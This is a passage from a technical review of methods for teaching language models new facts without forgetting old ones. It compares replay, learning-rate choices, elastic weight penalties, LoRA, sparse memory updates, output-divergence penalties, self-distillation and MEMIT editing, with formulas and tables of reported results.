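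Each model's average score on thirteen standard benchmarks of general ability changed by no more than one point. The largest drop was on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, where the two OLMo 2 models scored six or seven points lower.

Repeated updates did not increase forgetting either. Öncel and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on three half-years of text in order. Its score on questions from before 2024 fell only from 53.6 to 53.5. On questions from the latest half-year it scored 58.9, compared with 59.1 when trained on all the text in a single pass.

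The new knowledge also remained after later fine-tuning. After the same instruction tuning, an updated Llama-3.1-8B answered 47% of the newer multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 38% for a version without the update.

Öncel and colleagues attribute the models' lack of forgetting mainly to old content in the new crawls. Only 30% to 40% of the addresses in the crawls they used had never appeared before. The rest were pages that had been crawled before, some altered since and some not. Training on a new crawl therefore includes a good deal of unplanned replay.

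One objection is that if most of the "new" text is old, we would expect the model to keep its old knowledge, so the finding is weak evidence about how continued training works. Öncel and colleagues reply that anyone updating a real model would face the same overlap. The training data of most models is secret, so nobody can remove every page a model has already seen, and earlier work found that removing duplicates across crawls lowered the quality of the text.

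This is a good defence of the experiment as a practical test, which is what most owners need. It does not show that repetition caused the result. That would require a second run with the repeated pages removed, which should be possible for OLMo 2 because its training data is public.

The *TiC-LM* crawls also contained pages repeated from month to month, yet without replay the models still got 8.5% worse on older web text. So repetition does not prevent every kind of forgetting over a decade, although it may be enough for widely repeated facts over a year or two. When Li and colleagues removed pages that had already appeared within a ten-month window, excess perplexity on older NumPy documentation rose from 2.9% to 8.9%, but on unchanged Wikipedia passages it fell slightly, from 1.7% to 1.4%. These runs included 50% deliberate replay, so they did not test what happens when repeated pages are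 the only source of old text. They do suggest that rare subjects depend on repetition more than common ones.

### Answers gained and lost

A model's average score can stay the same while many of its individual answers change. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right both before and after an update, it may have kept the same 60, or it may have lost 15 and gained 15 others. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, argue for counting gains and losses separately because knowing one American president does not make up for forgetting another.

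Öncel and colleagues did this for all six models. Each cell gives the percentage of questions gained, the percentage lost and the net change.

| Model | Older, true/false | Older, multiple-choice | Newer, multiple-choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 26.0 / 9.3 / +16.7 | 7.8 / 5.7 / +2.0 | 11.8 / 6.0 / +5.8 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 20.7 / 13.1 / +7.7 | 2.9 / 4.0 / −1.0 | 6.2 / 1.5 / +4.7 |
| OLMo2-1B | 20.0 / 12.3 / +7.7 | 15.1 / 11.7 / +3.4 | 11.3 / 8.2 / +3.2 |
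| Llama-3.2-3B | 13.3 / 10.4 / +3.0 | 8.2 / 10.8 / −2.6 | 8.8 / 2.4 / +6.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.2 / 8.5 / −0.3 | 4.8 / 3.7 / +1.1 | 5.2 / 2.1 / +3.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7.7 / 10.2 / −2.5 | 1.7 / 1.6 / +0.2 | 2.3 / 1.1 / +1.2 |

Of the older true/false questions, OLMo2-7B went from wrong to right on 26.0% and from right to wrong on 9.3%, a net gain of 16.7 points. That net gain is doubtful, because the same paper reports accuracies of 62% before and 69% after, a gain of only about 7 points.

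The improvement on older facts comes mostly from the true/false questions. On multiple-choice questions, the average net change is only half a point, and two models got worse. Part of the true/false gain also doesn't reflect better knowledge. On true/false questions about older facts, Gemma's macro-F1 rose by 10 points but its accuracy rose by only 4, which fits a model dividing its answers more evenly between true and false.

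Another test by Öncel and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They wrote questions from pages published after the last training crawl, so the models could not have read about the events. Five of the six models still improved, and the average gain across all six was 2.8 points. Öncel and colleagues take this as evidence against memorisation. It also shows that scores can rise without the models learning the tested facts. The gain was more than half of the 4.3 points gained on newer questions, although the two sets of questions are not strictly comparable. The most convincing evidence of learning is the last column of the table, where every model improved.

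Gains and losses went together. Öncel and colleagues pooled 191 pairs of gain and loss rates from different models, learning rates, training sets and LoRA settings, and found a correlation of 0.68. The best-fitting line was

lost = 0.60 × gained + 2.5 points

An update that gains 20% of the answers therefore typically loses 14.5%, for a net gain of 5.5 points. On this line, updates that gain less than about 6% lose more than they gain. In practice, 82% of the settings gained more than they lost, but none gained a lot while losing almost nothing.

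Öncel and colleagues explain this by overlap between stored facts, as in the toy memory earlier. Guessing could produce some of the same pattern. Two models that answer true/false questions at random will disagree often, and on a quarter of the questions the first will be right and the second wrong. Harmon and colleagues estimate the share of answers lost by chance as

(1 − accuracy before)(1 − accuracy after) / (k − 1)

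where k is the number of options. For OLMo2-7B on older true/false questions, this is 0.38 × 0.31, or 11.8%. It exceeds the 9.3% that the model actually lost, so all those losses could have been changed guesses. The formula gives the same figure for answers gained by chance, which leaves the net change as it was.

This correction is probably too strong for a light update, because it assumes that the model guesses afresh each time. On that assumption, Llama-3.2-1B would have lost about 17% of its older true/false answers by chance, but it lost only 10.2%, so the correction would reduce its forgetting to zero even though its accuracy fell. Still, a larger update changes more guesses in both directions, so gains and losses would rise together even if the model overwrote no facts. Counting only the answers that the base model gives twice, as suggested earlier for the unchanged set, would help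 to separate overwritten facts from changed guesses.

### The size of the step

At a very low learning rate, the model hardly changes and learns little. Raising the rate increases both learning and forgetting, and at the highest rates the losses equal or exceed the gains. The best rate is in between, but it varies considerably between models. The table gives average macro-F1 over older and newer Daily Oracle questions at three peak rates that Öncel and colleagues tried.

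| Model | No update | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | About 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 46 | 46 | 48 | 51 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 47 | 46 | 42 | – |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 51 | 53 | 53 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60 | 61 | 61 | – |
| OLMo2-1B | 45 | 50 | – | 44 |
| OLMo2-7B | 53 | 60 | – | – |

Öncel and colleagues recommend a learning rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁵ for factual updates and suggest tuning it on held-out questions. That rate was best for Gemma, the only model they tested at nine rates. For OLMo2-1B, almost the same rate left the model worse than before the update, while a rate about 26 times lower improved it by five points, so tuning the rate is safer than relying on the recommended value.

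They also report that facts and general ability need different learning rates. At a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, Gemma's Daily Oracle score fell to 45, but its average on the thirteen benchmarks kept rising, from 46% without an update to 52%. Most of this rise came from three tests. One was BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, where the score rose from 38% to 62%. The two scores add up to 100%, as they would if the model had switched from always giving one answer to always giving the other. Gemma's arithmetic score fell from 55% to 47%. So a rate chosen on general benchmarks can damage factual recall, but the result is weak evidence that high rates improve general ability.

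A short trial can also lead to the wrong choice of learning rate. Li and colleagues tuned theirs on the first ten months of updates, where a peak of 10⁻⁴ looked best on both older and current text. That was a thirtieth of the peak in the original training. With a peak half as large, excess perplexity after all 113 updates would have been lower on older months (6.4% instead of 7.5%) but higher on current months (3.5% instead of 2.7%). A peak of 10⁻³ was far worse on both, at 21.8% and 8.7%.

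Lower learning rates slow training because the model needs more steps to learn the same amount. Marek and colleagues found that as they lowered the rate, the number of steps grew in inverse proportion, while the reduction in forgetting levelled off. When they used replay, mixing old text into the new, they could train at a high rate and finish much sooner without the forgetting that rate would otherwise cause. The learning rate and replay therefore work best when adjusted together.

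The learning rate applies equally to every token, although few tokens carry facts. Hu, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-Learning Online Adaptation of Language Models*, found that plain fine-tuning on a stream of articles taught older models very little, even at a well-tuned rate. In their example, a text names Rishi Sunak as prime minister and then begins a new sentence with "Reports". A slightly outdated model may already assign "Rishi" a fairly high probability, so that token produces a small loss, while "Reports" produces a large one because almost any word can start a sentence. Hu and colleagues trained a small network to weight each token by how much training on it helped a model answer questions about the article. This substantially improved learning on three sets of news and Wikipedia text.

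Training fewer weights can teach a model about as much as training all of them. Öncel and colleagues repeated their update of Gemma with LoRA, which trains a small addition to each weight matrix. The best large additions scored 52, compared with 51 for full training, and smaller ones reached 49. For Llama-3.2-3B on newer questions, LoRA scored 52.5 and 53.4 at two sizes, compared with 54.0 for full training and 48.4 for no update. LoRA used less memory than full training but was no faster.

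### Better text and fuller models

Training on more new text helped little. Öncel and colleagues compared their 6 billion tokens of highly rated text with 40 billion tokens chosen by a looser standard. Gemma and Llama-3.1-8B scored the same with either set, while OLMo2-1B gained about two points from the larger one. Seven passes over the smaller set barely improved Gemma's score further.

They conclude that quality matters more than quantity. But in the two models they tracked during training, scores stopped rising within the first third of the run. If extra training adds little after that point, the larger set would not have helped much even if its text had been equally good. In addition, Daily Oracle's questions are about news, while the filter selects educational pages, so many of the tested facts may be missing from both sets. Despite these doubts, an owner can still start with a small,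 carefully chosen set and stop when the scores level off.

Some models also learned much less than others from the same kind of text. Öncel and colleagues relate this to the number of tokens per weight in each model's original training. OLMo2-7B, with about 555 tokens per weight, gained 9 points on newer questions, while Llama-3.2-1B, with about 7,260, lost 1 point. In between, gains mostly shrink as the ratio rises, but Llama-3.1-8B gained only 2 points despite a fairly low ratio of 1,870. With six models, the correlation of −0.63 could easily be due to chance, and the models also differ in design and training data.

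Marek and colleagues have better evidence because they controlled the earlier training. They trained two models with 6 million weights on English and Spanish text, one on 20 tokens per weight and the other on 17,000, and then fine-tuned both on Spanish. With a penalty for changing old predictions, the first model improved its Spanish without getting worse at English. The second could improve in one language only by getting worse at the other, however strong the penalty. A model this small reaches capacity far sooner than a modern one, so the experiment does not show that Llama-3.2-1B had reached its own. But it does show that replay has a limit, because a model near capacity can learn more only by losing something it already knows.

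## Limiting how far the model moves

Replay protects old knowledge by training on it again. Another approach is to limit how much an update changes the model. The limit can apply to the size of each weight change, the number of weights that training may alter, or the shift in the model's output probabilities. Any of these limits will reduce forgetting if it is tight enough, because forgetting requires the weights to change. A limit is worth using only if it prevents more forgetting than a lower learning rate or an earlier stop would for the same amount of learning.

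### A penalty on changing important weights

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced elastic weight consolidation, which adds a penalty to the loss on the new data:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + Σ (λ/2) F_i (θ_i − θ_i*)²

Here θ_i* is the value of weight i before the update, and F_i is the weight's importance, estimated by averaging the squared slope of the log probability of the model's outputs with respect to that weight over old data. Near a minimum of the old loss, this average approximates the loss's second derivative, so shifting one weight by δ raises the old loss by about F_i δ²/2. The penalty acts like a spring pulling each weight back toward its old value, with a stiffer spring for more important weights.

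The role of λ is easiest to see with one weight. Let the new loss be (a/2)(w − w_new)², with its minimum at w_new. Setting the slope of the total loss to zero gives

w = w_old + [a / (a + λF)] (w_new − w_old)

The weight stops partway between its old value and the one that best fits the new data. For a = 1, F = 4 and a distance of 1 between the two values, the results are:

| λ | Share of the distance moved | Rise in old loss | New loss remaining |
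|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2.00 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 20% | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 2.4% | 0.001 | 0.48 |

Setting λ = 1 minimizes the sum of the two losses, so the result matches joint training on old and new data. But with a single weight, stopping early can produce the same results as the penalty. For example, training without a penalty and stopping halfway gives the same losses as λ = 0.25.

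The advantage appears when a model can learn the same thing by changing different weights. Suppose the new data requires two weights to rise by a total of 1, in any combination, and their importances are 9 and 1. Plain training raises each by 0.5, which increases the old loss by 1.25. With a weak elastic penalty, the weights rise by about 0.1 and 0.9 instead. The model learns almost as much, and the old loss increases by only 0.45, about a third as much as with plain training.

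Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, creating each new task by applying a fixed shuffle to the pixels of every image. With an equal penalty on every weight, the network kept more of the first task but could not learn the second properly. Weighting the penalty by importance let it learn the second without losing the first. They also trained a network on ten Atari games in turn and scored it out of 10, with one point for each game played at human level. Without the penalty, the network never scored above 1. With it, the network could play several of the games, though less well than ten separate networks. A replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, confirmed the reduction in forgetting on digit tasks and found that the network learned new tasks slightly less well.

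### Why importance is hard to estimate

The penalty treats each weight separately, so it misses how weights act together. Suppose an old answer depends only on the sum of two weights, each with an importance of 1. Raising both by 0.1 increases the old loss by 0.02, but the penalty is only 0.01. Raising one by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 leaves the old loss unchanged, yet the penalty is still 0.01. If 100 such weights all rise by the same amount, the penalty underestimates the increase in old loss by a factor of 100. Recording every interaction would require a number for each pair of weights, or about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ numbers for a model with 7 billion weights.

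Kirkpatrick and colleagues found a related error in their own estimates of each weight's importance. They added random noise to a network trained on a single game. Noise that mostly avoided the important weights did less harm than evenly spread noise, so the estimates were useful. But noise confined to changes that should have had no effect, according to the estimates, did just as much harm as the first kind. They concluded that the method was overconfident about which weights were unimportant.

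Another difficulty is that a fact the model is nearly certain of adds almost nothing to the importance of any weight, although a large enough change to the weights can still erase it. For a choice between two answers, the fact's contribution is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the model's preferred answer. This product falls from 0.09 at p = 0.9 to about 0.001 at p = 0.999.

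A model's owner may also lack the old data needed to estimate importance. RecAdam, the optimizer introduced in *Recall and Learn* (2020), avoids this by giving every weight the same importance. It compensates by changing the balance during training. If s rises from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve, the loss is

s · L_new + (1 − s) · (γ/2) Σ (θ_i − θ_i*)²

RecAdam's penalty dominates early in training, then its weight falls and the new data matters more. The settings are the penalty's strength (γ) and the timing and steepness of this shift. *AdaptSum* (2021) used RecAdam for continued pretraining because it doesn't need the original data, but noted that its earlier successes came from fine-tuning models of a different design on different tasks. In TemporalWiki, RecAdam had lower perplexity than plain training on both changed and unchanged facts in three of the four monthly updates, though the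 model was small and older, and the test was imperfect.

*Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) instead uses substitute data to estimate importance in the small matrices that LoRA trains. Its penalty preserved about 4 percentage points of old performance that LoRA alone lost, and a broader mix of substitute data preserved more. A larger λ reduced forgetting more but made learning slower or less complete. Jiang and colleagues likewise conclude that weight penalties work only as well as their estimates of importance.

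Even perfect estimates of importance would not distinguish facts worth keeping from outdated ones. If the old data repeatedly names Sunak as the current prime minister, the penalty protects that answer too. The owner would have to remove outdated passages before estimating importance.

### How LoRA limits an update

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and adds the product of two thin ones:

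W = W₀ + (α/r) AB

If W₀ has m rows and n columns, A has m rows and r columns, and B has r rows and n columns. The rank r is the main setting, and α scales the matrix added to W₀. Training usually starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the model is unchanged at first.

A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns holds 16,777,216 weights. For this matrix, LoRA trains 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers at rank 16, or 0.8% as many, and 12.5% as many at rank 256. LoRA saves memory because the training program needs to store gradients only for the numbers it changes.

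The rank limits how many independent directions the change can have. At rank 1, the addition can shift the matrix's output only along a single line, whatever the input. At rank 16, it has 16 independent directions. But rank doesn't limit the size of the shift, which depends on α, the learning rate and the length of training. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA generally forgot less than full fine-tuning even when both fitted the new data equally well, but could forget more at high learning rates.

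### Why LoRA looks safer for code than for facts

Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, trained Llama-2-7B on code and mathematics. Some runs used up to 20 billion tokens of raw text, and others used smaller sets of instructions with answers. To measure forgetting, they averaged the scores on three tests of common sense and school science. The table gives the best score on the new skill and a score for old abilities from late in training, so the two sometimes come from different points in a run. LoRA's rank is 256 except where marked.

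| Training data | New skill, LoRA | New skill, full | Old abilities, LoRA | Old abilities, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, raw text | 22.4% | 26.3% | 61.7% | 54.5% |
| Mathematics, raw text | 20.3% | 29.3% | 61.6% | 61.3% |
| Code, instructions | 49.8% | 49.7% | 50.9% (rank 64) | 41.4% |
| Mathematics, instructions | 63.4% | 64.2% | 56.7% | 55.9% |

LoRA was clearly better than full training only for code instructions, where at rank 256 it learned as much and forgot less. Weight decay and dropout, two common ways of restraining training, did not have this advantage. For mathematics, LoRA reduced learning more than it reduced forgetting. Raising the rank generally increased both learning and forgetting, so choosing a rank mostly means choosing a point on the trade-off between them.

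Biderman and colleagues also found that the changes full training made to the code model had a rank 10 to 100 times higher than typical LoRA ranks, and that this rank grew with more data. This may explain why LoRA fell behind on raw text. They recommend LoRA for instruction data but not for continued pretraining. However, LoRA nearly matched full training in experiments by Öncel and colleagues on web-scale factual updates.

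In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 21,036 questions generated from a public database, each with ten different prompts. The model answered 2,732 of them correctly with every prompt and 14,373 correctly with none. They then trained rank-1 LoRA adapters on between 1 and 3,000 of the facts that the model never got right.

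| Facts trained | Learned | Always-correct facts now never correct | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 67.7% | 38.2% |
| 1 | 100% | 5 | 68.2% | 35.9% |
| 10 | 100% | 409 | 61.5% | 30.5% |
| 50 | 100% | 392 | 66.0% | 30.6% |
| 100 | 98% | 314 | 66.3% | 30.4% |
| 500 | 100% | – | 64.9% | 29.0% |
| 3,000 | 98% | – | 57.9% | 29.4% |

TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions. Learning ten facts erased 15% of the facts the model had previously answered correctly every time, more than learning a hundred did. With a batch size of 16 and ten passes through the data, learning ten facts takes only about ten training steps. LoRA trained about 1.8 million parameters, or 0.02% of the model's size.

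The ten-fact model often repeated the same few answers. The number of different answers across all the prompts fell from 48,136 to 22,804, and one answer, the French town of Alençon, came up 9,393 times. Overused answers accounted for 29% of the 409 losses. This resembles the common shift described earlier, in which corrections that point the same way add up instead of cancelling. A rank-1 addition may encourage it, because every correction to a matrix has to push the output along the same line. The updated model also answered every question, including the 15% that the original model had declined to answer.

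Adding known facts to the training data gave mixed results. With one known fact for each of 3,000 new ones, the MMLU score recovered from 57.9% to 62.3%, and the model still learned 92% of the new facts. With ten known facts for each new one, the model learned only 48% of the new facts, and the MMLU score was 55.4%.

These findings are compatible with those of Biderman and colleagues because the two studies used different baselines. Biderman and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, while Pletenev and colleagues compared it with the original model. LoRA damaged old abilities in both studies, and full fine-tuning, which Pletenev and colleagues did not test, might have damaged them more. Peng and colleagues, who compare the two studies, argue that the type of task and the part of the network trained both matter. Pletenev and colleagues trained only the feed-forward layers, which learn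 facts well but also store most of the old ones. Their learning rate of 10⁻³ was also twice the highest that Biderman and colleagues recommend. They tested recall of individual facts, which common-sense questions hardly measure.

### Changing only a few memory slots

The number of trained weights is a poor guide to how much a model will forget. In the small transformer of Peng and colleagues, a LoRA addition to the feed-forward layers had about a quarter as many trainable parameters as the layers themselves. After learning a new search procedure, the model kept 26% of its memorised sequences with LoRA and 28% when the whole layers were trainable. Training only a random quarter of the feed-forward units let it keep 39% and learn the procedure about as well as with LoRA. LoRA's product AB can change every entry of the matrix, whereas a sparse update leaves most of the original weights unchanged.

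Lin and colleagues are more selective about which weights they train. Their model has a memory layer, a large table of slots from which each token uses only a few. They train only the slots that the new text uses heavily and the pretraining text uses rarely. In the toy memory, this is like writing at keys that overlap little with the old ones.

Researchers taught new facts to otherwise similar models and tested them on Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into a search engine. When the models had learned the new facts equally well, their scores on Natural Questions had fallen by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse updates. Sparse updating is the only weight restriction discussed here that largely preserved old facts while the model learned new ones.

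Most existing models have no memory layer. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds one to a pretrained model and reports fast learning with little forgetting on two sets of factual questions. Full fine-tuning learned little in the same experiments, which suggests that it was a weak baseline. Choosing memory slots by a different formula improved retention when the new data gave only a weak training signal.

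Changed facts could be harder to learn with this method. If the old answer is stored in slots that much other text also uses, the selection rule will tend not to update those slots. Training would then have to outweigh the old answer by changing other slots.

### Measuring a change in behaviour

Two models with very different weights can give the same answers, and a small weight change can alter many answers. A more direct measure is the change in output probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from distribution p to distribution q is

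KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

The divergence from the old distribution p to the new distribution q, KL(p‖q), is zero when the two are identical. Suppose the base model gives Sunak a probability of 0.9 and Starmer 0.1. If an update makes them equally likely, the divergence is 0.37. If it reverses them, the divergence is 1.76. KL(q‖p) generally has a different value.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used this measure to explain why reinforcement learning seemed to cause less forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning trains a model on answers from another source. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, with dozens of settings for each method. At similar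 scores on the new task, reinforcement learning left scores on earlier tasks almost unchanged, while fine-tuning lowered them.

To find out why, they used an image classifier small enough to train many times. Its new task was to recognise whether a digit was even or odd, and any even label counted as correct for an even digit. They compared how well different measures of change predicted forgetting on an older task, classifying clothes. The table gives R², the share of the variation in forgetting that each measure explains.

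| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence from base to updated model, on the new task | 0.96 |
| KL divergence in the opposite direction | 0.93 |
| Change in weights, scaled by importance | 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations | 0.52–0.55 |
| Change in weights, unscaled | 0.34 |

For the language models, the first measure explained 71% of the variation. Importance-scaled weight changes gave a weak result, which casts doubt on the premise of elastic penalties, at least in this small network.

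Other experiments tested whether the divergence causes forgetting or only correlates with it. For the classifier, the researchers calculated the set of correct labels closest to the base model's predictions. Ordinary fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. On the chemistry task, training a model only on its own correct answers worked much like full reinforcement learning, while an offline method that also used wrong answers behaved like fine-tuning. Forgetting therefore depended mainly on how close the training answers were to what the model would already have produced.

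The math shows why this helps with skills. If a model answers correctly with probability c, the always-correct distribution closest to the model's own keeps its correct answers in their existing proportions. Its divergence from the base model, KL(new‖old), is −log c, or 0.69 when c is 0.5. Training the model to always give one fixed answer that it currently gives 1% of the time requires a divergence of 4.6.

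A changed fact leaves much less choice than an equation that can be solved in many ways, because a question such as who the new prime minister is has only one right answer. If the original model gives the right name once in a million attempts, an updated model that always gives it must diverge by about 13.8 nats on that question. Reinforcement learning would also rarely get started, because the model has to produce the right answer before training can reward it. *RL's Razor* includes no test on new facts.

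The rule may also fail to predict forgetting across different sets of facts. When Kaplan and colleagues taught a model about invented places, realistic names damaged its knowledge of old facts far more than random codes did, although its answers to the new questions must have changed by roughly the same amount. Divergence on the new task cannot account for that difference unless it reflects overlap with the old facts. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know the mechanism by which a larger divergence does more harm.

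### Penalising changes in the answers

A penalty can apply to the model's output probabilities instead of its weights. During training, Kaplan and colleagues compared the updated model's outputs with the original model's and added a loss when they diverged. This is a form of distillation in which the original model provides the target probabilities.

In the experiment with known and unknown questions, plain fine-tuning reduced accuracy on other known facts to 78%. With the output penalty, accuracy was 91%, and the model learned new facts at a comparable pace. Methods that restricted the weights instead ended between 78% and 84%. This is direct evidence that limiting changes to a model's outputs can greatly reduce forgetting of facts with little effect on learning.

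Updated facts may not benefit as much. Suppose the penalty KL(old‖new), with strength λ, applies to the changed question itself. If the model can adjust each probability freely, the best distribution after training is

q = (target + λp) / (1 + λ)

where p is the old distribution and the target gives the new answer a probability of 1. If the old model gave Sunak 95% and Starmer 1%, Starmer leads only when λ is below about 1.06. For a new fact, where the model's favourite wrong guess has 5% and the right answer 1%, the right answer leads up to λ = 25. A setting that works well for new facts could therefore stop the model from giving up an outdated answer. The owner can avoid this by leaving the answers to updated questions out of the penalty.

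### A model that learns from itself

In Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, the target probabilities come from the model itself after it has seen the new information. The method needs a question and a demonstration, such as a worked answer. Each training step works as follows:

1. The model, acting as the student, answers the question without seeing the demonstration.
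2. A copy of the model, the teacher, receives the question and the demonstration. It calculates the probability of each possible next token at every point in the student's answer.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
4. The teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's, so the teacher improves gradually.

On-policy training uses text that the model has just produced. If the student writes "The prime minister is Rishi Sunak", both copies agree on the first words, so little needs correcting there. They differ at the name, where the copy that sees the demonstration gives "Starmer" a higher probability. Unlike reinforcement learning, this method works even if the student would never have written "Starmer" on its own.

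SDFT also avoids training the model to imitate someone else's wording. *MixSD* (2026) proposes that forgetting comes from training on tokens to which the model assigns low probability, and measures how unlikely they are by the base model's average loss on the training answers. The token that carries a new fact will usually be unlikely, but the words around it need not be. A related method has the original model rewrite the answers before ordinary fine-tuning. *InstructReplay* (2026) points out that both methods are abbreviated SDFT, so their reported results are easy to confuse.

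Shenfeld and colleagues tested how well Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned new facts using Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, after the model's knowledge cutoff. GPT-5 wrote questions and answers from about 200,000 tokens of these articles. Some test questions were indirect, such as which countries needed international aid that year.

| Method | Every detail correct | Correct as far as it goes | Indirect questions |
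|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Continued pretraining on the articles | 9% | 37% | 7% |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 95% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 100% | 98% |
| No update, right article in the prompt | 91% | 100% | 100% |

Self-distillation worked almost as well as giving the model the article, and its largest gain over fine-tuning was on the indirect questions. Giving the teacher the article without the demonstrated answer lowered the share of fully correct answers from 89% to 75%.

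The comparison slightly favours self-distillation. The researchers allowed self-distillation up to four passes through the data but tried at most two for fine-tuning, which they say usually stopped improving after one pass. Continued pretraining was trained only on the original articles, a small amount of text with little repetition.

The paper does not report how much old knowledge the model lost in this test. Its retention results come from teaching the model three skills. The base model averaged 65.5% on six older tests.

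| New skill | New skill, fine-tuning | New skill, self-distillation | Old tests, fine-tuning | Old tests, self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 66.2% | 70.2% | 53.4% | 64.5% |
| Tool use | 63.2% | 70.6% | 56.0% | 65.4% |
| Medical questions | 35.5% | 40.2% | 60.2% | 65.4% |

For skills, self-distillation improved both scores. But the average of the old tests is a poor measure of how well the model retains facts. After fine-tuning on chemistry, the model's score for following instructions fell by 39 points, while its score on MMLU, the broadest test of knowledge, fell by 7. For the other two skills, fine-tuning lowered the MMLU score by less than 2 points, so there was little factual forgetting to prevent. Much of the measured benefit comes from preserving the way the model usually responds.

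That is still useful because factual training data often consists of short answers, which can change how a model responds. Fine-tuning a reasoning model on medical answers without any reasoning shortened its responses by 29% and lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%. Self-distillation shortened responses by only 9% and raised accuracy to 43.7%.

Self-distillation takes about 2.5 times the computation of fine-tuning and four times the training time. It also needs a model that makes good use of its prompt. On the chemistry task, self-distillation did worse than fine-tuning with a 3-billion-weight model, but better by 4 points at 7 billion and 7 points at 14 billion. The student sometimes copied phrases such as "Based on the text" from the teacher, even though the student had been given no text. Ignoring the first few tokens during training mostly fixed this.

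The disaster questions also had no earlier answers for the model to replace. When a fact has changed, the teacher has to answer from the demonstration instead of its own weights, and Li and Goyal found that models sometimes keep using an old fact even with the new one in the prompt. An owner can check for this with little compute before training by giving the base model each demonstration and seeing whether it gives the new answer. If it doesn't, self-distillation will train the student on the old answer.

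## Rewriting individual facts in the weights

The methods described so far train a model on text in many small steps. Knowledge editing instead changes selected facts by altering a few weights. In its most common form, called locate-and-edit, researchers find the layers that recall facts and then calculate new weights for them from a formula. The formula has a setting for how strongly to protect old knowledge, so in simple cases we can work out the trade-off exactly.

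### One layer as a memory

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues introduced MEMIT in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022). Most later work modifies this method or uses it for comparison. To locate facts in the model, they took 501 true statements that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, completed correctly. They added noise to the model's representation of each subject, which lowered the probability of the right answer. Then they restored one internal state at a time and measured how much of that probability came back. Feed-forward layers 3 to 8, at the last token of the subject's name, mattered most.

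Each of these layers multiplies its input by one matrix, transforms the result number by number, and multiplies it by a second matrix, W. MEMIT treats W as a memory like the toy one described earlier. The key is the vector that enters W at the subject's last token, and the value is the vector that comes out. An edit has two stages:

1. **Finding the target.** Gradient descent finds a vector that makes the model give the new answer when it replaces the internal state at the last of the six layers.
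2. **Writing it.** The program calculates a change to W in each layer in turn, so that together they produce that vector. Each layer makes up part of the gap that remains.

The key encodes the subject but not the relation, so Michael Jordan's sport and birthplace share the same key. If an edit makes him a baseball player, the second stage cannot change his sport and protect his birthplace. The vector from the first stage has to encode both the new sport and his birthplace.

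### The trade-off in a formula

For each layer, MEMIT finds the change Δ that minimises

λ · (average of ‖Δk‖² over old keys k) + Σ ‖(W + Δ)k_j − v_j‖²

The second term is the error on the new facts, each with a key k_j and a target value v_j. The first is the disturbance to old outputs, and λ sets its weight. Nobody has a list of a model's old keys, so Meng and colleagues estimate the average from a sample of inputs to the layer. The solution is

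Δ = R Kᵀ (λC + K Kᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K are the new keys, the columns of R are the corrections v_j − W k_j, and C is the average of kkᵀ over the old keys.

In the simplest case, the old keys are spread evenly over all directions. C is then a multiple of the identity matrix, and we can rescale λ so that λC becomes λ times the identity. For one new key k of length 1 with correction r, the solution reduces to

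Δ = r kᵀ / (1 + λ)

The output at k moves 1/(1 + λ) of the way to its target. At an old key whose cosine with k is c, the output shifts by c/(1 + λ) of the correction. For c = 0.2:

| λ | New output moves | Old output shifts by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91% of the correction | 18% of the correction |
| 1 | 50% of the correction | 10% of the correction |

The larger λ cuts both the disturbance and the learning by 45%. When old keys are spread evenly, raising λ therefore has no advantage over taking a smaller step. In the toy memory, λ = 1 would leave the output halfway between Sunak and Starmer, and any higher value would make the edit fail.

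Meng and colleagues typically set λ to 15,000, which is about 0.92 in the table's units (15,000 divided by the 16,384 dimensions of a GPT-J key). The best value depends on the model, and *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) uses 15,000 for GPT-J but 4,000 for LLaMA. ROME, MEMIT's predecessor, writes one fact at a time and has no such setting. According to *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024), both methods aim to preserve old outputs while storing new ones, but ROME requires the new value to be stored exactly, while MEMIT fits it only as closely as the first term allows.

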